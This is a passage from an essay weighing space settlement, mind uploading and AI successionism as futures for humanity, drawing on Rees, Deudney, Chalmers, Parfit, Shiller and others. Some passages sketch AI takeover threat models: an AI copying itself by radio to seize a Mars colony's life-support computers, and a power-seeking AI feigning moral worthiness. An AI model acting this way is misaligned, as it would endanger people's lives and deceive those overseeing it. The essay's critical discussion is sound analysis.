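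The bigger difficulty is that there is no obvious reason for the change from flesh to electronics to start on Mars, since nearly all computers and AI researchers are on Earth. Rees has also given the best argument that machines would reach space without settlers. In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), he and the astronomer Donald Goldsmith argued that robots can explore space for much less money and without risking lives.

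Astronauts need air, water, food, living space, protection from radiation and a return trip safe enough for governments to accept. Rees thinks a crewed Mars mission could cost NASA a trillion dollars. The Space Shuttle failed on only 2 of its 135 flights, and each failure was a national trauma, but he considers even that level of safety unrealistic for Mars. Meanwhile, robots keep improving. In Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney explains that probes have become cheaper because they use general advances in computing and communications. Keeping a person alive in space still costs about as much as it did 50 years ago.

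Rees grants that a human geologist might notice things on Mars that a rover would miss, but he expects AI to close that gap within 10 or 20 years. If he is right, AI-controlled robots will do most of the exploring, mining and building before many settlers arrive. Any settlers who later became electronic would then have to find a place among machines with no human ancestors. Rees seems to accept this possibility, since he writes in an essay for BBVA OpenMind that he expects advanced AI to prefer space to the Earth. Some of it may go there soon. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

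An advantage in space would decide the contest only if it brought power over people on Earth, and for now it would bring little. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2023), Peter McCluskey cites a finding that natural resources made up only 3 per cent of the wealth of rich countries in 2014, so a supply of metal from asteroids wouldn't make anyone dominant. Energy could matter much more in the long run. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that collected a thousandth of the total would have roughly two million times as much as our planet receives. Machines could build and run the collectors without life support.

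### Mars in 2026

No one has yet travelled to Mars. In 2017 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, aimed to send the first crew in 2024. In February 2026 he announced that the company had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon. He thought this might take less than 10 years, and a city on Mars more than 20. Ships can leave for the Moon at almost any time and arrive in days, whereas good launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months. Musk still hoped to begin work on a Mars city in five to seven years.

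A base is also much easier to build than a society that could survive without Earth. The University of Colorado Boulder reports that a self-sustaining colony of a million people would take at least 100 years, not counting the time needed to develop the ships. Rees doesn't expect mass emigration, because nowhere else in the solar system is as comfortable as even Antarctica or the top of Everest.

Settlers can't found a new species unless they can have healthy children, and no one knows whether they could. No human has conceived or given birth in space. Japanese researchers kept freeze-dried mouse sperm on the International Space Station for nearly six years, then used it on Earth to produce healthy pups. The same group later grew mouse embryos on the station for four days, and some reached the stage at which they would normally implant in the womb. In December 2025 a mouse that had spent two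 weeks on China's space station gave birth after returning to Earth. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the beginning of reproduction and don't show whether a mammal could go through pregnancy, birth and childhood in the gravity of Mars, which is 38 per cent as strong as Earth's.

Radiation is a more measurable danger. NASA's Curiosity rover recorded about 0.64 millisieverts a day on the Martian surface, which adds up to about 170 millisieverts over a nine-month pregnancy. The US limit for a pregnant radiation worker is 5 millisieverts. Settlers could reduce their exposure by living underground, as Rees suggests.

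### How long each change would take

Natural evolution is far too slow to affect the contest. In Carnegie Council's *On the Future* (2018), Rees says that humans took a million years or more to evolve from earlier species, while technology could produce posthumans in "centuries or even decades". The table compares his estimates with those for Mars and AI, counting a generation as 25 years.

| Change | Estimated time | Generations |
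|---|---|---|
| A new human species through natural evolution | A million years or more | 40,000 |
| A new species on Mars through engineering | A few hundred years | About 12 |
| A self-sustaining Mars colony of a million people | 100 years at best | 4 |
| AI that outperforms most professionals at almost any desk job | 24 years (experts' median date of 2050) | 1 |

The engineered species also can't begin to diverge until there are settlers. Dyson guessed that private settlements would spread through the solar system from about 2085. He got this date by taking the 128 years between Columbus's first voyage and the Pilgrims' arrival in Massachusetts and adding them to 1957, when the first satellite went up. The comparison is imperfect because space settlers, unlike the Pilgrims, would have no breathable air when they arrived. If settlement begins in 2085 and engineering takes 200 years to produce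 a new species, it will appear in 2285, more than two centuries after the experts' median date for AI. Even if engineering took only 50 years, the new species would appear 85 years after that median date.

AI could shorten the wait. Robots could build homes on Mars before anyone arrived, and advances in biology might solve the problems of pregnancy and radiation. But settlers who got there this way would depend on AI from the start. Enhanced people could reach space ahead of advanced AI only if AI progress stalled or governments stopped it for a century or more.

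### Strangers and enemies

Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020) is the fullest argument that settling space would make people less safe. Deudney calls space expansion "an expensive suicide cult" for humanity. According to Boston Review's article *Dark Skies*, he expects separated colonies to diverge through evolution, cyborgs and AI until the solar system contains many politically independent worlds whose inhabitants have little in common. These worlds would have good reasons to arm themselves, since anyone who can divert an asteroid away from the Earth can also aim one at it. The Earth's strong gravity would make it hard to defend, because rockets must reach 25,000 miles an hour to escape it, while an attacker on the Moon or Mars could send something down much more easily. Fear of attack would give every world an excuse for authoritarian government.

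In a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, Émile Torres extended Deudney's argument to the settlement of other stars. Torres's summary of the paper, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), begins with neighbours who can't read each other's intentions. If one buys a knife for protection, the other sees a threat and buys a gun. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when both sides want peace. Species with different emotions and languages would find it even harder to trust each other.

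On Earth, people escape the dilemma by setting up a government that can punish whoever attacks first. Torres argues that no government could do this across interstellar distances. A call for help from the star Gliese 581 would take about 20 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to get there. Threats of retaliation wouldn't work well either, because victims might not know which of many possible attackers had struck them, and a surprise attack might leave them unable to retaliate. A peaceful species might then strike first because it feared what its neighbour could do later.

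The philosopher John Danaher drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same distances. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), he pointed out that people usually fight over something they both want, or because they feel threatened by someone nearby. Colonies 200 light years apart would share no resources and rarely communicate, so they would have little reason to care about each other. He thought a crowded Earth might be more dangerous.

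Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that Torres had treated Mars and other galaxies as if they posed the same problem. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, which is no obstacle to government. Between stars, an invader would arrive after an enormously expensive journey to face defenders with the resources of a whole planetary system, while billions of other stars were undefended. Ćirković also argued that people will diverge on Earth too, as they change their bodies and minds, and that enemies on the same planet can reach each other much more easily. This last point is strong, because although Deudney and Torres have shown that differences could be dangerous, keeping everyone at home wouldn't prevent them.

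Within the solar system, the best answer to Deudney is political. Crawford (2022), in a review of *Dark Skies*, proposes bringing colonies into a federation from the start. He argues that, measured by how long a message takes to cross it, the solar system is smaller today than the thirteen American states were in 1787. But a federation also has to enforce its laws. In 1787 a soldier could travel about as fast as a letter, whereas a message reaches Mars in minutes and a police force would need about six months. A colony that depended on supplies would probably obey anyway, but a self-sufficient one might not.

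Crawford agrees with Deudney that settling space without any common government would be very dangerous. He thinks that, over the next few centuries, someone would then be more likely to aim an asteroid at the Earth than a natural impact would be to destroy civilisation. Even a very small chance of someone doing so would be enough to make this true. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate of the risk of human extinction from an asteroid as about one in 100 million per year, or three in a million over three centuries.

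Deudney proposes that people give up colonies for at least several centuries and use space for science and monitoring treaties on Earth. That might prevent a war between human worlds, but it wouldn't keep machines out of space unless the ban covered them too. If governments stopped people from settling space but let companies send AI, they would leave the rest of the solar system to machines.

### Can distance protect the weaker side?

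On Bayesian Investor, McCluskey finds a reassuring precedent in Britain's settlement of North America, Australia and New Zealand. By his count, Britain fought its own colonies for only about 11 of the next 400 years. He adds that colonisation was bad for many people who weren't British, but sees no parallel in space, where nobody lives yet.

If AI becomes much more capable than people, however, it could follow human settlers who went to Mars to get away from it. The settlers might be in a position like that of Aboriginal Australians, whose distance from Britain protected them only until the British had ships that could make the voyage.

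Ćirković expects defenders to have the advantage unless one side has vastly better technology, which he thinks unlikely between two groups descended from humans. A superintelligence facing a human colony would have such technology. The journey would also be easier for it. Rees notes that a trip of several years is barely harder for a robot than one of six months, while people have to carry their food and air.

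AI might not need a spacecraft to reach Mars. A colony there would rely on computers to manage its air, water and power, and probably on AI to maintain them. An AI system on Earth could send a copy of itself by radio, with the signal taking between 3 and 22 minutes to arrive. If it could take over the colony's computers, it would control the settlers' air supply. Unlike people on Earth, who can survive a long power cut, settlers might die within a day of losing power.

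A more hopeful possibility is that AI would not want to follow. Moravec and Stock both imagined machines that preferred space and left the Earth to people. Such machines could leave people the sunlight that reaches the Earth, collect all the rest, and lose only one part in two billion. They would still have to care enough to do it, because otherwise even that tiny loss might be too much. People who went to Mars would also be moving towards the territory that machines are supposed to prefer.

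Rees, in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, gives a reason to expect restraint. Natural selection made people aggressive, but posthumans would design their successors and needn't make them aggressive or expansionist. Ćirković agrees that such beings would leave much of this inheritance behind. But he also argues, in the same paper, that an AI devoted to making spaceships would defeat one devoted to making paperclips, and would then fill the universe with its own values. That would be selection for expansion, even among designed machines. Even if most machines stayed where they were, those that expanded would end up in the most places.

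A colony could still save the human lineage from some disasters. Rees argues in BBVA OpenMind that a self-sustaining community elsewhere would survive even the worst catastrophe on Earth. This is true of a pandemic or a nuclear war, and perhaps of an AI that destroyed civilisation along with the power stations it ran on. A colony would be much less likely to survive an AI that could build its own rockets. It would also have to be self-sufficient before the disaster, and present estimates put self-sufficiency in the middle of the next century at the earliest.

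## Would a merged or replacement successor still be us, and does it matter?

If everyone alive gradually moved from a brain to a computer, perhaps nobody would die, but *Homo sapiens* would end. People who expect merging with AI to save humanity usually have individuals in mind, while people who call it extinction mean the species. Nearly everyone alive today will be dead in 100 years, but nobody calls that extinction, because other people will have taken their place. To judge whether merging saves humanity, we therefore have to ask both whether a merged or uploaded person would still be the same person and what would be lost if the species ended.

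### One neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a person could survive the loss of their whole brain comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who published it in 2010. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), an excerpt from that paper, describes a finer version of Moravec's robot surgery, in which tiny machines each learn how one neuron responds to signals and then replace it. Because each machine does exactly what its neuron did, the rest of the brain carries on as before and the person's behaviour doesn't change.

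Chalmers begins with consciousness, because an upload that felt nothing would be no use to the person uploaded. As neurons are replaced one by one, consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade away or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have to turn a fully conscious person into one with no experience at all. If it faded, the person would at some stage see only in black and white, say, but still describe colours as well as ever and sincerely believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe and concludes that consciousness would most likely stay throughout.

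But people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, a rare result of brain damage, are blind but insist that they can see. That makes fading a little easier to believe, though these patients bump into furniture and other people soon notice, whereas a partial upload would make no such mistakes.

The conscious being at the end might still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines that doctors replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month for 100 months. The man is called Dave, and the argument runs as follows:

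1. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't turn its owner into a different person.
2. So Dave is the same person after one month as before, the same after two months as after one, and so on up to 100.
3. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C.
4. So the fully electronic man at the end is Dave.

Arguments of this form can go wrong. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Similarly, perhaps Dave survives a little less each month. Chalmers replies that our brains replace their matter all the time, and that if gradual replacement kills Dave, it may be killing us. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a person has to keep the same atoms. It is weaker against someone who thinks a person is a living organism, because ordinary replacement keeps the organism alive and Dave's doesn't.

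The argument also covers only replacement parts that do what the old ones did. Dave ends up with the abilities he started with, although he might run faster. Someone who merges with AI to keep up with it wants parts that do more. Chalmers thinks a person could survive that too, if the changes come one at a time and enough of their psychology carries over at each stage. That seems right for a better memory, but it is less clear for changes to what someone wants or how they make decisions, which competition might also reward.

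### A copy while the original lives

Suppose a machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and runs a copy on a computer. Chalmers calls the man BioDave and the copy DigiDave. Most people would say BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could turn him into Dave. Uploading that destroys the brain differs from this case only in that BioDave dies.

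Chalmers also gives an argument for the opposite conclusion. If Dave survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he should survive one that takes an hour, a minute or a second, and then it is hard to see why doing it all at once would kill him. The two conclusions can't both be true. Chalmers leans towards survival, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his own brain, and he considers gradual replacement the safest method.

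The philosopher Susan Schneider is much less willing to take the risk. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, retells Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain condition that could kill him at any moment, pays a company to move his mind into an android. After the scan, he finds that he is still in his own body. The android takes over his legal identity, and Jake, still ill, goes to live on the Moon. Schneider concludes that having the right pattern of memories and thoughts can't be enough to make someone Jake, since both he and the android have it.

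Schneider thinks survival may also require a continuous path through space and time, which Jake has and the android lacks. If so, a customer who pays for an upload is buying a replacement. She also warns more broadly that enough changes may leave a different person, so people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

*Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide* reports an article by Schneider in the *Financial Times* that called merging "suicide for the mind". She used a Greg Egan story in which every child receives an implant, called the jewel, that learns to imitate the brain until it can take over. Schneider doubts that the jewel could ever be you, however well it works. The brain and the jewel exist side by side for years, so removing the brain looks like killing the original. This argument is strong against the jewel but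 weaker against a part that replaces a few neurons and works with the rest, because then there is never a second complete mind.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, the philosopher Clas Weber argues that people can survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. He is responding to Keith Wiley and Randal Koene, who think people can survive both procedures or neither. They calculate that replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second would take about 1,000 days. They then imagine doing it faster and faster, and argue that there is no particular speed at which the person would no longer survive.

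Weber replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. If a garage replaces your car's parts over many years, you still have the same car, but if the mechanics scrap every part overnight and build the same model from new ones, you have a new car. In gradual replacement, each state of the car largely causes the next, whereas in sudden replacement the mechanics cause nearly all of the result. The same would be true of brains, with a scanner and a factory in place of the mechanics. This gives a principled reason to accept gradual uploading and refuse sudden uploading, but Weber's causal links come in degrees, and it is unclear how many of them a person needs to remain the same person.

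Asking an upload would not settle whether the original person had survived. DigiDave would say that he was Dave and that the procedure had gone well, whether or not Dave had died. Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly electronic brains who behave normally, most will accept that uploading is survival. He is probably right that most would accept this, but the friends and relatives would behave normally whether or not the originals had survived, so uploading could become common without anyone finding out whether it kills its users.

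### Does survival matter?

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that we can keep what matters in survival without remaining the same person. Suppose surgeons put the two halves of Dave's brain into two new bodies, and each half works well and remembers his life. They can't both be Dave, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick either one. Yet if only one half had survived the operation, we would say that Dave had lived, and it would be strange to regard a second success as his death. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and character that pass from one time to another.

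On this view, DigiDave gives Dave almost everything worth wanting from survival, even if the two aren't the same person. Even if Schneider is right that uploading ends a life, that might not be very bad. Jake Sullivan, on his way to the Moon, would find that hard to accept. Parfit considered a similar case, in which a traveller learns that he will die within days while his replica lives on. He held that this was about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted that he couldn't always feel that way.

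Parfit's view also gives people who merge a reason for caution, because psychological connections fade as a mind changes. If someone kept 95 per cent of their memories, habits and aims each year, they would notice little difference from one year to the next, but after 50 years only about 8 per cent would remain. An unbroken chain of connections would link the person to their successor, but the two might have very little in common. This happens to some extent in an ordinary life, but rapid enhancement could make it happen much faster, and a mind that lived for thousands of years would have far longer to change.

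| What survival requires | Gradual replacement | Scanning, destroying and copying |
|---|---|---|
| A living human brain or body | Death | Death |
| Continuing memories and character | Survival | Probably survival |
| A later brain that the earlier one largely caused (Weber) | Survival | Death |
| Nothing, because connection matters more than identity (Parfit) | What matters continues | What matters continues |

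Philosophers disagree about which row is right. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, in which 34 per cent favoured a psychological view of identity and 17 per cent a biological one. The survey also asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter; 38 per cent called it survival and 31 per cent called it death. The 2020 survey asked about uploading itself, which about 27 per cent called survival and 54 per cent called death.

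Someone who adds an implant to a healthy brain survives in every row of the table, unless it changes their mind beyond recognition. But present implants do very little to help people keep up with AI. Replacing the whole brain might help more, but the theories disagree about whether the person would survive it. Altman's hope that merging is our best chance therefore depends on a disputed theory of identity in the case where merging would be most useful. Even if everyone survived, no *Homo sapiens* would be left, so we also have to ask which successors would be worth having.

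### Should AI inherit the world?

AI successionists think that a good enough heir needn't contain any human part. The philosopher Derek Shiller gave a careful defence of this in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", which the journal *Bioethics* published in 2017. His reasoning is roughly:

1. If we can make the world much better for those who come after us, at a fairly small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
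2. It will probably become possible to build artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including traits that give them much better lives than ours.
3. The planet's resources could support those creatures instead of humans.
4. So we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Most people already accept the opening premise when they argue for leaving a stable climate to their grandchildren. No one would have to be killed, since people could stop having children. But many people would consider that an enormous loss, because they want children and want their languages, friendships and unfinished work to have a future. The argument also treats people as replaceable, but parents who have good reason to make their child happy have no reason to exchange her for a happier one.

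It also matters a great deal whether artificial successors would be conscious. Chalmers's neuron argument gives some reason to think that an electronic system could be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a brain, but it gives little evidence either way about an AI with a quite different design. Suppose AI lives would be ten times as good as ours if AI were conscious, and worth nothing if it weren't. If the chance that it is conscious were 1 in 20, a world of AIs would have half the expected value of a world of humans. Above 1 in 10, the world of AIs would have the higher expected value, but replacing humanity would still risk losing everything, because nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious.

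Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, relies more on continuity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that biological extinction is "not the point", because human understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness "can go on without meat humans". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the most power. He allowed that these beings might be augmented humans rather than AIs.

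Many people who fear AI would accept most of that forecast. The forecast alone doesn't justify welcoming the outcome, so Sutton also compares AIs to children. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay that Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but societies do restrain grown children who try to kill people. Parents also have some idea of what a child will be like, because children share their biology and grow up in their care. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that people like Sutton were "playing dice with humanity's future", and that he thought this should be a crime.

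The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a higher standard than Sutton. His "worthy successor" is an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on this idea, where Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool.

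Faggella's requirement that a successor be worthy gives people a reason to go slowly, since an AI that felt nothing would fail it but might still take over. However, nobody has a test for worthiness. Chalmers points out that there is no "consciousness meter", and an AI that wanted power would have an obvious motive to appear worthy. If people handed over the world by mistake, they could not take it back.

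In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit, a critic of successionism, argues that it appeals to people because it relieves the pain of thinking about AI's risks by making replacement sound heroic or inevitable. He thinks this pain is worse for people who are also impressed by AI's progress. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false. The belief that we will all merge with AI and live forever could comfort people in the same way.

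### Successors who grow out of people

Most transhumanists want humanity's successors to be transformed versions of existing people. This has a clear advantage over starting again with machines. An enhanced person begins with human memories, affections and loyalties, and can judge each change before making the next. We also know that the person was conscious before being enhanced. An AI could lack all of this from the start, and a mistake in its design might affect every copy.

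A human origin doesn't guarantee a good successor, however. An emulation of Stalin would keep Stalin's values, which would make it a terrible heir for everyone else. The advantage of a human origin also shrinks as people change. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (2024) uses "transhuman" for an intermediate form between a human and a posthuman. After enough intermediate forms, little might remain of the loyalties that made a human origin attractive. People who care about what their heirs value should then prefer a kind AI to a ruthless posthuman. Those who care more about lineage than character could reasonably prefer the posthuman.

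### Are AIs descendants too?

The economist Robin Hanson's *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* argues that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. Hanson counts future AIs as our descendants. He says he means this literally, because in the general theory of Darwinian selection a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it to. Features can be passed on through culture as well as DNA, and Hanson thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

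AI systems inherit a lot of human culture by learning from our books, arguments and jokes. A present-day language model arguably has more in common with its human readers than our distant biological descendants on another planet might. If we mostly want to pass on our culture, Hanson's view is more reasonable than it first sounds.

But almost anything can have descendants under this definition. Hanson says that a kicked pebble has descendants, though not very valuable ones, if it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, and that a novelist has them too. Readers of the post replied that calling AIs descendants gives nobody a reason to care about them. People love particular children, and care about humanity for traits such as the capacity for human experience, not because either fits a definition. Evolved creatures usually indulge their descendants, but it doesn't follow that they should.

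Hanson partly answers this by saying that the descendants who most deserve indulgence are those that inherit more of our features, need our support, do little harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely. An AI that killed or impoverished humanity would badly fail the harm criterion, since our children are also our descendants. Descendants and rivals are also harder to separate than Hanson suggests. AI systems can be both, because they already live alongside people and do work that people used to do.

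### The case for the present species

*Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a Business Insider report that Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk, at Musk's 2015 birthday party, of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human. Bernard Williams gave a fuller defence of a similar view in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens, far wiser than we are, who arrive to run human affairs for our own good. If a human argued for letting them, Williams thought, the remaining question would be which side that person was on.

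Williams was right that people don't have to judge humanity from a neutral standpoint. They may care more about their own children than about better-behaved ones next door, and they may care about their own species in a similar way. But just as love for one's children doesn't justify robbing the neighbours, loyalty to humanity would not entitle people to mistreat billions of AIs if they turned out to be conscious.

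The Catholic Church bases its defence on dignity. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document of January 2025, argues that a person's worth comes from having been created in the image of God, not from skills or achievements. If that is true, Shiller's comparison between human lives and better artificial ones is mistaken from the start, and greater intelligence would not entitle a machine to take humanity's place.

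The many people who don't believe in God can still accept that worth doesn't depend on ability, which is also the basis of equal rights for disabled people. But dignity protects persons more clearly than it protects a species. The Church opposes IVF, yet it regards a child conceived that way as fully human, and it would presumably regard a child with edited DNA the same way. It is hard to say at what point a heavily altered descendant would stop having human dignity. So this argument gives strong reasons not to kill or discard anyone now living, and weaker ones for keeping the human genome as it is.

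### Does transformation count as extinction?

In 2026 these disagreements became a dispute about names. In her Vox article, Sigal Samuel warned against "AI successionists", and the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström wrote about people who welcome the end of humanity. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes Samuel's explanation that successionists believe AI could become our moral superior, and so think it wrong to hold AI back or even align it with human values.

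Torres objects that this excuses too many people. Altman and others want to merge with AI or upload themselves, rather than have independent machines displace us "like an invasive species", but if everyone did this, our species would still disappear. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* likewise argues that because AI can't become biological, people could join AI's "team" only by becoming digital, so Altman's best case would be human extinction.

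Not everyone would have to change. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", on which posthumans live alongside ordinary humans, from a "replacement view", on which they take our place. The 2023 Salon article didn't explain why losing power would lead to extinction, but Torres now argues that ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted for something else. Torres therefore considers coexistence "totally implausible".

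Torres has shown that coexistence between humans and posthumans would be fragile, which is worrying, but not that anyone who favours enhancement favours extinction. People keep elderly relatives, pets and nature reserves without needing them for anything, and posthumans who had once been human might have brothers and sisters among the unchanged. But people have also wiped out many species that were in the way, so kindness would be a poor guarantee of our survival. Torres concedes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of Torres's examples, would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

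Even if coexistence failed, it would matter how the species ended.

| Future | Does it kill people? | Does the species end? | Do the heirs grow out of existing people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No |
| People stop having children and leave the world to AI | No | Yes | No |
| Everyone uploads gradually | Only if uploading is death | Yes | Yes |
| Some people upload and the rest refuse | Only if uploading is death | Only if those who refuse die out | Yes |

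Palaeontologists use the term pseudoextinction for a species that disappears by evolving into another. Torres is right that universal uploading would be extinction by the strict definition, which counts living members of *Homo sapiens*. But most people fear extinction because they imagine everyone dying. If Chalmers is right about gradual replacement, universal uploading could end the species without anyone dying, and calling it extinction would be accurate but misleading. If a person is a living organism, however, uploading would kill everyone who tried it, and "extinction" would be the right word. The dispute is therefore partly about language, but it also depends on whether people can survive the transformation and whether the species matters apart from the people in it.

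The labels "merged" and "replacement" are hard to apply even to a single sentence. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars was a "great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that machines should replace us, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying. Altman had used "biological bootloader" in 2017 for the fate that merging was supposed to prevent. Musk didn't mention humans dying out, but he described no role for them after they launch superintelligence.

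### Who gets to choose?

Altman says that he wants the science-fiction future to come true "for all of us". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* raises the question of who will own the computers that run digital minds, and predicts that the rich will keep the technology for themselves. Neither offers much evidence, but costs suggest that the rich would at least be the first to use it. The price of sequencing a human genome fell about 100,000-fold in the two decades after 2001. If the $86 billion cost of mapping a human brain fell by the same factor, a map would still cost about $860,000, not including the cost of running the simulation.

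Whoever ran the computer could pause, copy, alter or delete an uploaded person. Agreeing to be uploaded wouldn't protect anyone from a later owner, and there would be no brain to go back to. A fair system would need laws that guaranteed uploads computing power and rights over their own code. The Nation also suggests that uploads could share memories and personality traits until they merged into one mind, leaving it unclear who could give or withdraw consent.

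People might also upload because they had little alternative. Chalmers writes that he would gladly choose gradual uploading over staying in an "increasingly slow biological embodiment". That choice is free for a philosopher with a secure income, but less so for someone who could not otherwise earn a living, particularly when nobody can tell them whether they would survive the operation. Making uploading cheap for everyone would reduce inequality but add to the pressure to upload, since employers could then expect it.

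If 99.9 per cent of the world's 8 billion people chose to upload, the 8 million who refused would probably still outnumber everyone alive when farming began. Some people would also reject Shiller's proposal and go on having children, however good the arguments against it. Truly voluntary replacement would therefore almost certainly leave *Homo sapiens* in existence. For the species to end, somebody would have to force those who refused, or take so much of the land, energy and food that they died out. Stock's prediction that people who stay biological could eventually disappear needs an explanation of how that would happen.

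Someone who declines to be uploaded still can't opt out of living in a world that AI runs. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company, who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it better than everyone dying, and Teslo found the attitude common in San Francisco. *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture by Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a similar and largely unspoken expectation that human primacy will end. Ball doesn't share the enthusiasm for this outcome, but he notes that people might live well under machines that cared about them. They would still have lost control over their future without being asked.

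Not everyone in the industry accepts this. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the AI researcher Jan Leike rejects the supposed consensus, and that another researcher, Boaz Barak, wants people to stay in control by using well-behaved AIs to monitor the others. Mowshowitz doubts that such plans would keep people in control, and thinks the only real alternative to a handover is not to build superintelligence. Not building it would protect people who want to remain as they are, but those who had hoped AI would cure, enhance or upload them before they died could fairly object that this decision was made without consulting them either.
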